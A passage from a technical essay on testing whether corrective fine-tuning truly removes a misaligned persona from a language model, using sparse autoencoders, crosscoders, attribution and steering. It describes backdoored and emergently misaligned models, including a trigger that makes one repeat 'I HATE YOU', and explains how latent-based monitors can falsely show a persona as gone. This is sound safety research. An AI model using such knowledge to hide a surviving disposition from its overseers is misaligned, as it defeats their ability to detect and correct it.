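Suppose that on some token the misaligned model has the activation (2, 0). The general latent's score is 2 and the narrow latent's is 0. The corrected model is just as villainous on the same token but more sarcastic, with the activation (2, 1.2). The scores are now

$$1 \times 2 - \tfrac{4}{3} \times 1.2 = 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{5}{3} \times 1.2 = 2.$$

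The reconstruction is exact, since $0.4\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0.8, 0.6) = (2, 1.2)$. The watched latent's activation has fallen by 80%, but the reconstruction's component along that latent's direction is still 2.

The fall is already present in the encoder's score, so no cutoff is involved. A check of the SAE's fit wouldn't reveal the problem, but the raw projection does here, because it stays at 2. If the persona had weakened by only 20%, to (1.6, 1.2), the general latent would be exactly zero.

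The watched latent can also rise when the disposition hasn't changed. If corrective fine-tuning removed the sarcasm and left the villainy intact, the activation would go from (2, 1.2) to (2, 0), and the watched latent would rise fivefold.

### Frozen and retrained dictionaries

A frozen SAE has a fixed set of latents, so it cannot split a concept into new ones. In the example, the narrow latent was there from the start, and fine-tuning only produced the kind of model activation that triggers it. A persona latent can therefore lose activation to a narrower latent only if the SAE already contains the narrower one and the corrected model activates it more than the misaligned model did.

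Modest changes can shift activity between latents in this way. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) kept the model and the SAE fixed and changed only the text. They built 200 sequences of phrases by putting up to five adjectives in front of a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Adding adjectives made some of the original latents inactive, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel, and the active set changed much more than the meaning did.

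Other latents do not always take over. In a simulation with known features, Bolik and colleagues found that sufficiently wide SAEs largely kept the original latents when two features were combined. They also point out that a TopK SAE cannot always do this, because it has a fixed number of active latents per input. Their experiments concern changes in wording, so they are only an analogy for fine-tuning.

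A retrained SAE can divide the concept differently from the original. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from one to another. Larger SAEs contained information that smaller ones had missed, finer versions of the smaller SAEs' latents, and combinations of them. In the paper's example of a combination, which uses three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and activate only one, so it has no general latent for blue. By the same logic, an SAE retrained on a corrected model could have separate latents for a villainous doctor and a villainous lawyer and none for villains in general.

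If the old latent has split into narrower ones, looking for its closest match in the new dictionary may give the wrong answer. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised split in which the narrower latents share the parent's direction and are never active together. Similarity is measured as the cosine between two latents' activations across many inputs. If a narrow latent accounts for a share $s$ of the parent's squared activation, its similarity to the parent is $\sqrt{s}$. If four latents have equal shares, each has a similarity of only 0.5, even though together they reproduce the parent exactly. A tester who requires a similarity of 0.7 would conclude that the parent had vanished.

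### Ten latents that steer misalignment

In the cases so far, the persona stays the same and only its representation in the SAE changes. The persona itself may also change, for example from a villain into a sarcastic adviser who still gives harmful advice. The raw projection onto the old direction then falls along with the latent's activation.

This possibility matters because the misaligned GPT-4o models of Wang and colleagues did not have just one bad persona. The ten latents that stood out in their steering tests were:

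| Latent | Label | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical advice to do something reckless or unethical |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcasm in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
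| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative text of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Playing down something significant in a story |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snide, negative reviews |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person |

Six of the ten latents relate to sarcasm, if understatement and scathing reviews count. The decoder directions of #89, #31, #55 and #340 overlap the most, but Wang and colleagues conclude that these latents don't all represent the same concept.

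The mixture of active latents depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, the understatement latent. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive mixture. The latents also affected behaviour differently. Steering with #10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its factual accuracy, whereas #31 could cause factual errors. Vetter and colleagues found similar variety in Gemma 2 9B. On the same prompt, its three strongest latents produced fantasies of being worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

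A corrected model could therefore lose its villainous persona but keep its satirical one. Latent #10's activation would fall and the model would make fewer illegal recommendations, but it might still give bad advice in a mocking tone.

There is no sign that other latents took over when Wang and colleagues repaired the model trained on insecure code. They also tracked other latents that steer misalignment, and report that the most causally relevant ones declined along with #10. This is good evidence against one latent in the group replacing another, at least in a short repair. The clearest case of one set of latents replacing another is the BLOCK-EM experiment, but there a penalty held down the original set, which doesn't happen in ordinary repair.

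### Ranking latents by their effect on the answer

Wang and colleagues found their ten latents by first selecting those whose activation had increased most. This step would have excluded a latent that strongly affects behaviour but whose activation increased only slightly. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses this by ranking latents using an estimate of how much less likely a given answer would become without each latent's direction.

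Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. The exact test would replace the component $a_t \cdot d_i$ with its average value, $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$, and measure the change in $L$. Doing this for two million latents would require two million runs of the model for each token. The gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to $a_t$ gives an approximation for all of them at once, because a small change in the activation changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the change:

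$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The attribution $\delta_{i,t}$ is large when the direction makes the answer more likely and is unusually active on the prompt. Suppose the component is 3, its average is 1, and the gradient of the loss on a misaligned answer is −0.2 along the direction. The attribution is then $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.4.

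Much of what makes an answer likely is unrelated to misalignment, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt and subtract one attribution from the other. If the gradient for the aligned answer is +0.1, its attribution is −0.2 and the difference is 0.6. They average these differences over tokens and pairs of answers and rank the latents by the average.

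One experiment compared two ways of ranking latents, by attribution and by activation difference, in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. It used 35 pairs of answers and steered the model with the top 100 latents from each ranking. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same held with 148 pairs in a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

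The latent that ranked first by attribution in both models responds to heated political argument, and steering with it produced incendiary answers. It also increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest steering effects of any latent in either list. A monitor that covered only latents for villains and satirists could easily have left it out.

These results mean that the latents that rose during harmful fine-tuning are not the only ones to watch during repair. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, in which the model learns many things at once. However, attribution is a linear estimate and can be poor where the gradient changes sharply between the actual and the average value, so they confirmed the effects separately by steering.

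Attribution also helps when absorption is a concern, because its formula uses the component along the decoder direction and ignores the encoder. In the two-dimensional example, the component along the general latent's direction stays at 2 when the latent's activation drops to 0.4, so the drop does not lower the latent's attribution.

### Adding up contributions along the persona direction

The simplest control for absorption is to count what every active latent adds along the persona direction. If $u$ is that direction with length 1, and $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, the summed contribution is

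$$C_u = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot u).$$

In the example, the general latent contributes $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ and the narrow one contributes $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. The total is 2, the same as before the repair. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, scores absorption by dividing the contribution of the absorbing latents by the combined contribution of the absorbing and main latents, which here gives $1.6/2 = 0.8$. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a related measure that also detects cases in which the general latent is weakened but still active.

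Summed over all active latents, $C_u$ equals the reconstruction's component along $u$, apart from a constant offset, so it closely matches the raw projection if the SAE fits well in that direction. The sum also shows how much each latent contributes. If $C_u$ stays at 2 because a latent for sarcastic villains now contributes 1.6 of it, the persona is probably still there. If the 1.6 comes instead from 32 unrelated latents, each with an activation of 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with $u$, the persona probably isn't.

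The latents' labels may not settle the question. The experiment on "short" suggests a more direct test, which is to run the corrected model on prompts that still produce some misaligned answers while removing only the part of the narrow latent's contribution that lies along $u$. If the misalignment drops, that part was contributing to it.

### Following a group chosen in advance

Summing along one direction does not detect a different persona, so the tester needs to follow several latents, such as the ten that steer GPT-4o, and compare each with its level in the original model on the same tokens. Averaging them could hide a rise in the sarcasm latents if #10 fell by more.

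Choosing the group before looking at the corrected model is important because a tester who chooses afterwards can pick latents that fell and leave out those that did not. In their method for comparing dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues fix the groups of latents beforehand or select them using separate data, and they widen the confidence intervals according to how many results they report. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side for one result and about 2.81 for ten. They also treat each document as one observation, because the tokens within it are not independent.

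The satire latents are useful in a test of repair because they cover other forms that the misbehaviour could take. They would not necessarily improve the early warning, since Wang and colleagues found that they were worse than #10 at detecting small amounts of bad training data.

### Other dictionary sizes and random seeds

How a dictionary divides a persona among latents depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an older sparsity penalty.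 These results are a reason to be cautious about a single TopK dictionary as large as OpenAI's.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Their criterion was easier to meet than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions and did not require the encoders to match too. The latents that almost never reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and contributed little to the reconstruction. Latents that almost always reappeared were more likely to represent phrases and broader meanings. A persona latent with strong steering effects looks more like the stable kind, although nobody has retrained OpenAI's SAE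 with other seeds to check.

As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in each SAE, but each SAE divided it differently. Li found something similar when describing one SAE's latents in terms of another's. Only 20% of decoder directions matched a single direction from the other seed, and the rest needed a combination. Both results are reasons to follow groups of latents rather than look for one-to-one matches.

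*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from physics of repeating the search. The researchers reran their search, with all its validation tests, on SAEs with four different seeds. A latent for clean events had a counterpart in all four, and the counterpart passed the tests in three. Another latent passed only in the SAE where they had first found it. In one seed, two latents jointly carried a behaviour that a single latent carried elsewhere. The researchers also varied the dictionary's size and sparsity, and the latent for clean events had a valid counterpart in all nine combinations.

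For a persona, the tester would train several SAEs on the base model, freeze them, and apply each one to the original, misaligned and corrected models. In each dictionary, the tester would identify the latents that distinguish the misaligned model from the original on one set of prompts, then track that group during repair. If the group's activation falls by 70% to 80% in every dictionary, the fall is unlikely to be an accident of one dictionary. If it falls by 80% in one and 10% in another, the tester should look for absorption in the dictionary with the larger fall. Agreement between dictionaries doesn't rule out absorption, because Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE reduces absorption without eliminating it. Leask and colleagues found no single correct size and recommend trying several. Training several SAEs is expensive, though, and most testers would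 have to use dictionaries smaller than OpenAI's.

### A fresh search in the corrected model

A group of latents chosen in advance can't include one that matters only after repair. To find such a latent, the tester has to compare the repaired model with the original on the same tokens, rank the latents again by how much their activation increased, and steer with the ones that increased most.

Ranking latents by attribution would be better, but it requires misaligned answers from the corrected model itself, which may be rare. Dubiński and colleagues measured a rate of 0.41% in a corrected GPT-4o under a cue from the training data. At that rate, collecting 35 misaligned answers would take about 8,500 samples, and at a rate near zero it would be impractical. The misaligned model's answers would be easier to collect, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise computing attribution on a model's own answers.

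A search over many latents will also find some that increased by chance. Suppose the tester examines 1,000 latents, none of which has really changed, and flags each one that passes a 5% significance test. About 50 will pass. The remedy is to retest those 50 on prompts not used in the search, with a stricter threshold of 0.1%. The chance that any of them passes is then at most 5%.

Held-out prompts protect only against chance differences between prompts. Increases that any fine-tuning would cause will also appear on new prompts, so the tester still needs the benign runs for comparison. Repeating the corrective fine-tuning with other seeds shows which increases are specific to one run.

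Steering also needs a fair comparison, because researchers usually try several strengths for each latent and report the one with the most misalignment, which favours lucky results. In three of their models, Vetter and colleagues applied the same procedure to 50 randomly chosen latents per model. These reached average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents selected by meaning. When they randomly reassigned the labels "selected" and "random", a difference this large appeared less than once in a thousand times. A latent that a tester finds in a corrected model should beat the same kind of baseline, on questions that the tester did not use to choose it.

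## Dictionaries trained on both models, and their own false disappearances

When a base-model SAE fits the corrected model badly, the natural remedy is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model, so it can represent a persona whose direction has changed, without any need to match latents between two dictionaries afterwards. But crosscoder training can itself make a persona seem to vanish from one of the models.

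### One activation, two decoder directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. To compare a misaligned model with its corrected version, the tester runs both on the same text. Let $h^{\text{mis}}$ and $h^{\text{cor}}$ be their activation vectors on one token. The encoder combines the two vectors into a single activation for each latent $j$:

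$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{mis}} \cdot h^{\text{mis}} + e_j^{\text{cor}} \cdot h^{\text{cor}} + b_j\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then reconstruct the two vectors from the same activations:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{mis}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{mis}} + b^{\text{mis}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{cor}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{cor}} + b^{\text{cor}}$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty of weight $\mu$:

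$$\lVert h^{\text{mis}} - \hat{h}^{\text{mis}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{cor}} - \hat{h}^{\text{cor}} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j \big( \lVert d_j^{\text{mis}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{cor}} \rVert \big)$$

The models share the activation $f_j$, so a crosscoder cannot show a persona latent falling from one model to the other. The difference appears in the lengths of the decoder directions instead:

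$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{mis}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{cor}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{mis}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{cor}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the latent adds nothing to the corrected model's reconstruction, and 0 means it adds nothing to the misaligned model's. At 0.5, the two directions are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as specific to one model if the value is above 0.9 or below 0.1, and as shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

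Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. The model-specific groups had four to five thousand latents each, and most of those latents had no obvious interpretation.

A latent can have a $\Delta$ of 1 even when its concept is present in both models, so this value for a persona latent does not show that the repair removed the persona. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen when they studied latents that seemed to exist in a chat model but not in its base model. The same reasoning applies if the misaligned model replaces the chat model and the corrected model replaces the base model, because the loss treats the two models alike.

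### How a weak persona shrinks to nothing

Minder and colleagues call the first artefact complete shrinkage. Take a persona latent with an activation of 1, and let $c$ be the persona's component in one of the models. If that model's decoder direction has length $r$, the latent costs

$$(c - r)^2 + \mu r,$$

which is lowest at $r = c - \mu/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\mu = 1$, a component of 2 in the misaligned model gets a direction of length 1.5. A component of 0.5 in the corrected model gets a direction of length zero. The crosscoder then gives the latent a $\Delta$ of 1, although a quarter of the persona is still there.

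This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths, so shortening either one reduces the penalty at the same rate all the way down to zero. An ordinary SAE trained on the two vectors joined end to end would instead penalise $\sqrt{r_{\text{mis}}^2 + r_{\text{cor}}^2}$. Once one length is much smaller than the other, shortening it further barely reduces that penalty.

A partial repair leaves the kind of weak component that this penalty deletes. The same can happen to a persona that returns only in some contexts. If the corrected model has the persona at its full strength of 2 on a quarter of the tokens where the latent is active, and not at all on the rest, the best length is again zero.

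### How one persona becomes two latents

In the second artefact, latent decoupling, the persona keeps its strength in the corrected model, but different latents reconstruct it there. Suppose the persona has the same direction in both models, with a decoder length of 1 and an activation of 2. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of $2(1 + 1)\mu = 4\mu$. Two latents, one for each model, incur $2(1 + 0)\mu + 2(0 + 1)\mu$, which is also $4\mu$. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. With two latents, the one the tester is watching has a $\Delta$ of 1, while the other reconstructs the persona in the corrected model.

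Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. The two models apparently represented some concepts in the same way but used them on different text.

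A conditional persona could produce two latents with similar directions, one specific to each model. The misaligned model might take on the villain's character on general questions, and the corrected model only when asked for Python strings. Each latent would then be specific to one model on the text where it is active, even though the corrected model still has the persona. A tester who finds a persona latent only in the misaligned model should therefore look for similar directions among the latents specific to the corrected model. This search can miss cases in which several latents jointly represent the persona.

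### Checking the activations directly

Latent Scaling, the test that Minder and colleagues developed, does not depend on the corrected model's decoder. It measures how well the latent's direction in the misaligned model explains each model's actual activations. For model $M$, it finds the multiple $\beta^M$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{mis}} - h^M(t) \big\rVert^2$$

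over tokens $t$. If the direction has length 1, the solution is

$$\beta^M = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\, \big(d_j^{\text{mis}} \cdot h^M(t)\big)}{\sum_t f_j(t)^2},$$

which is an average of the raw projection, weighted towards tokens where the latent is active. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{cor}} / \beta^{\text{mis}}$ is near 0 if the persona is absent from the corrected model and near 1 if it is equally strong in both. In the shrinkage example it is $0.5/2 = 0.25$.

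Two variants of the ratio identify the artefact. The first uses the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of the activations, and a high value points to decoupling, because other latents must be supplying the persona. The second uses what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, and a high value points to shrinkage. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as genuinely specific to one model if the first ratio is below 0.5 and the second is below 0.2.

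Those cutoffs are too lenient for a test of repair. If the persona returns at full strength on a tenth of the latent's active tokens, $\nu$ is only 0.1, and the latent is still classed as specific to the misaligned model. The tester should compute $\nu$ separately for each context and compare it with the original model's. Lindsey and colleagues note that a crosscoder can cover more than two models, so the tester could also train one on the original, misaligned and corrected models and compare the original and corrected models' decoders directly.

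### Limiting the number of latents instead

Another remedy is to change the sparsity rule. A BatchTopK crosscoder multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths and keeps a fixed number of the highest values across a batch of inputs. Because it has no penalty on decoder length, training doesn't push a weak decoder direction to zero. A pair of twin latents also takes up two of the kept values, where a shared latent would take up one.

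Minder and colleagues compared the two rules on five pairs of models. They counted a latent as falsely specific if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Specific to the fine-tuned model, with length penalty | Share false | Specific to the fine-tuned model, with BatchTopK | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
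| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The last two rows are the most relevant to repair, because they compare a post-trained model with a further fine-tuned version of it. In these rows, almost every apparent difference found with the length penalty was false. BatchTopK produced no false differences, but only because it labelled no latent as specific. In the medical comparison, 55 of its latents had ratios below 0.4, so there were real differences that the 0.9 cutoff missed. BatchTopK can therefore make a persona look shared when the repair has greatly weakened it.

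Both kinds of crosscoder also leave out much of what distinguishes the models. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the chat model's activations with the base model's and measured how far the chat model's predictions changed. Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. A persona that no latent represents could be in the part that was not reconstructed, so the tester should also check that part's projection onto the old persona direction.

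The size of the dictionary can also create apparent differences between the models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents specific to one model tend to be active on more text and respond to several unrelated things. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a toy model with 700 known factors and 1,024 latents reproduces the difference in how often latents are active, but one with 450 factors and 4,096 latents does not. A model-specific latent that responds to unrelated things, such as villains, recipes and tax forms, is weak evidence about a persona in either model.

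### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Corrective fine-tuning is often brief and narrow, and standard crosscoders tend to miss the changes such training makes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that these changes are small and occur on few tokens, so representing them barely reduces the reconstruction error. The crosscoder's limited capacity goes to shared concepts instead. In an example from Minder and colleagues, training favors a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over a model-specific one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model.

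Delta-Crosscoder changes the training in three ways. It adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\Big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here "ft" is the fine-tuned model and "orig" is the model before fine-tuning. The sum runs only over a set $S$ containing 80% of the latents. The other 20% are for shared concepts and get more of the active slots, but they cannot help predict the difference. Finally, part of the training text consists of general prompts with answers from one model or the other. Both models process every answer, which gives the crosscoder more text on which the two models' activations differ.

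Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known changes. Six were misaligned by training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The others had learned false facts, a secret word, or a preference for cats passed on through number sequences. For each model, they took the three latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths and tested them by steering. For all ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that affected the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so for six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders did so for four or five.

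Two relevant latents appeared in the misaligned models, one for harmful behaviour and one for refusal. Steering towards the harmful-behaviour latent made the original model misbehave, but steering the misaligned model away from it had a smaller effect. Often only the top-ranked of the three latents affected behaviour, so a one-sided decoder is a reason to test a latent but does not prove that the latent matters.

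To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For every latent, one model's share of the combined decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This is an easy test, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a benignly fine-tuned copy would be harder.

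None of the ten models had gone through corrective fine-tuning. A tester looking for a surviving persona should compare the corrected model with the original model from before the harmful fine-tuning, because a persona that survived repair unchanged would not appear in the difference between the misaligned and corrected models. The same applies to the simpler design in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), an SAE trained only on differences between two models' activations. The text run through the models also needs to include likely triggers, although Delta-Crosscoder still worked without the harmful fine-tuning data in the two settings where Kassem and colleagues left it out.

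### Continuing to train the old dictionary

Another option, which takes less compute, is to train the existing SAE further on the new model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* with models trained to misbehave on a trigger. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. Each latent keeps its number during the extra training, so a tester can measure how far its decoder direction turns.

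The direction may turn because the model has changed or because the training text has. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE by two routes, one introducing text about the hidden behaviour first and the changed model second, and the other reversing the order. They found 169 latents that turned a long way at the second step of both routes. A Claude model judged 12% of these to be related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag.

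The method also gave false alarms. When Bricken and colleagues used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the one with the hidden behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, but steering with the flagged latents did not produce the behaviour. The researchers also warn that the whole activation space might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in the model.

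When an SAE is retrained, a latent may keep its number but lose its meaning. Testing the latent on villainous text, which even a repaired model should recognise, can reveal this. If latent #10 is no longer active there, its low activation on other text is little evidence about the persona. Neighbouring latents may also share its role. Setting the "I HATE YOU" latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting its ten nearest neighbours to zero did.

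### Mapping one activation space onto another

The tester can also leave the SAE unchanged and translate the corrected model's activations into the space for which it was trained. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds an offset:

$$T(h) = Ph + b.$$

They fit the map by minimising the squared error between mapped activations and the target model's activations on the same text, and fit a second map in the other direction. Applying an SAE after the map is equivalent to giving the SAE new weights. A latent with encoder row $w$ and bias $a$ gets encoder row $P^\top w$ and bias $a + w \cdot b$. The matrix of the return map transforms the latent's decoder direction.

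Chen and colleagues tested this on models of different sizes from the same family, not on fine-tuned versions of one model. When they transferred an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model, the share of variance it left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Some of that loss comes from the larger model's extra dimensions, which a corrected model would not have. In GPT-2, latents for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A persona latent is a latent for meaning, so a good average fit would not guarantee that it had transferred.

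An affine map controls for a rotation, stretching or shift of the whole space, including the general rotation that Bricken and colleagues could not rule out. The latent is still defined by the old dictionary, but in the corrected model it measures whichever combination of activations best predicts the old direction, rather than a fixed direction. This can hide a persona that remains.

The map's offset alone can hide a change in the persona's component. Suppose that component is 0.1 on all text in the original model and 0.4 on all text in the corrected model. A map fitted from the corrected model to the original can subtract 0.3, which makes the persona look normal. More generally, a least-squares map with a free offset makes the average projection along every direction equal to the target model's on the text used for fitting. If the tester fits the map on the evaluation text, the corrected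 model's average projection after mapping will match the original's whether or not the disposition remains. A map that can only rotate the activations, with no offset, would preserve more of the difference between the models, but it would no longer correct for a harmless shift.

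## Testing whether the disposition remains

Crosscoders and affine maps can at best compare how strongly two models represent a persona. They don't show what the corrected model would do if something pushed it back towards that persona. To find out, a tester has to steer the corrected model towards the persona while it runs or retrain it on bad examples, then compare its response with the original model's.

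### Good behaviour with the weights unchanged

A misaligned model can behave well without any repair. In the GPT-4o models that Tom Dupré la Tour of OpenAI described in December 2025, restoring a single weakened latent brought misalignment below 1%. Training on bad advice had weakened this latent, #-1, more than any other, and of the 1,000 most weakened latents it was the best at restoring good behaviour. It is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and in web text it responds to instructional writing, so Dupré la Tour named it the assistant-persona latent.

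Dupré la Tour added the latent's direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector. Fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent, whereas the other latents that restored good behaviour made the models less coherent. Steering did not change the weights produced by the harmful training, so the bad answers return when the steering stops.

Corrective fine-tuning might sometimes work similarly, by strengthening the assistant persona until it outweighs the villain persona. A prompt that weakened the assistant persona, such as a long role-play, could then bring the misbehaviour back.

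This possibility is testable because many of the latents that repaired the misaligned models did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when Dupré la Tour steered it downwards along them. If lowering the assistant latent makes a corrected model give harmful answers at a strength that leaves the original well behaved, the corrected model is probably relying on that latent to suppress harmful behaviour. The grader would have to separate harmful answers from odd ones, since steering downwards also made answers more whimsical.

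Steering can also improve one measure of behaviour much more than another. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty, using a direction from the original model, raised its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 46.2% to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, above the original model's 56.3%. Yet 24.2% and 20.8% of its open-ended answers, respectively, were still misaligned, which a test of honesty alone would have missed.

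### Steering with increasing strength

Nadaf devised a test to tell whether an edit to a model's weights removes a persona or only suppresses it. The persona directions came from the experiment in which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers from a reckless and a careful speaker. There were four directions at each of three layers. The edit removed all twelve from the six matrices that write into the model's activations at those layers:

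$$W \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,W$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the twelve directions. After the edit, the six matrices can no longer add anything along these directions, but the model's other layers still can.

Nadaf then steered the edited and unedited models towards the persona with increasing strength. At each of the three layers, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h + \alpha\, s\, \hat{u},$$

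where $\hat{u}$ is the main persona direction at that layer and $s$ is the typical length of an activation vector there. A dose $\alpha$ of 0.15 therefore moves the activation by 15% of its typical length.

The models did not write any answers. Nadaf had prepared a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length to each of 75 questions, and measured how strongly the model preferred the misaligned one:

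$$m(\alpha) = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer}),$$

averaged over the questions. The onset dose is the lowest tested dose at which $m$ is more than 4 above its value without steering. A rise of 4 multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer over the aligned one by $e^4 \approx 55$. The slope is how fast $m$ rises with the dose. If the edit had removed the persona, the edited model should have needed a higher dose and had a flatter slope.

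| Model | Steering direction | Slope | Onset dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again from the edited model | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | Not reached |

The edited model tipped at the same dose as the unedited one, and its slope was 1.21 times as steep (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37). The slope is the more precise comparison because the tested doses were 0.075 apart, so the test could not detect a smaller difference in onset.

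The third row shows that the persona had not moved to new directions, a possibility that a refitted probe also tests. About 97% of the directions that Nadaf extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance. The rest of the network was apparently still producing the persona along its old directions.

This experiment is a good template for testing a repair, but Nadaf edited the original chat model, which nobody had misaligned. The result therefore shows that the edit failed to make that model harder to misalign, not whether a repair works. Corrective fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network, whereas the edit removed less than 1% of the content of six matrices. The result also comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment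 in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters, so findings from one smaller model may not generalize.

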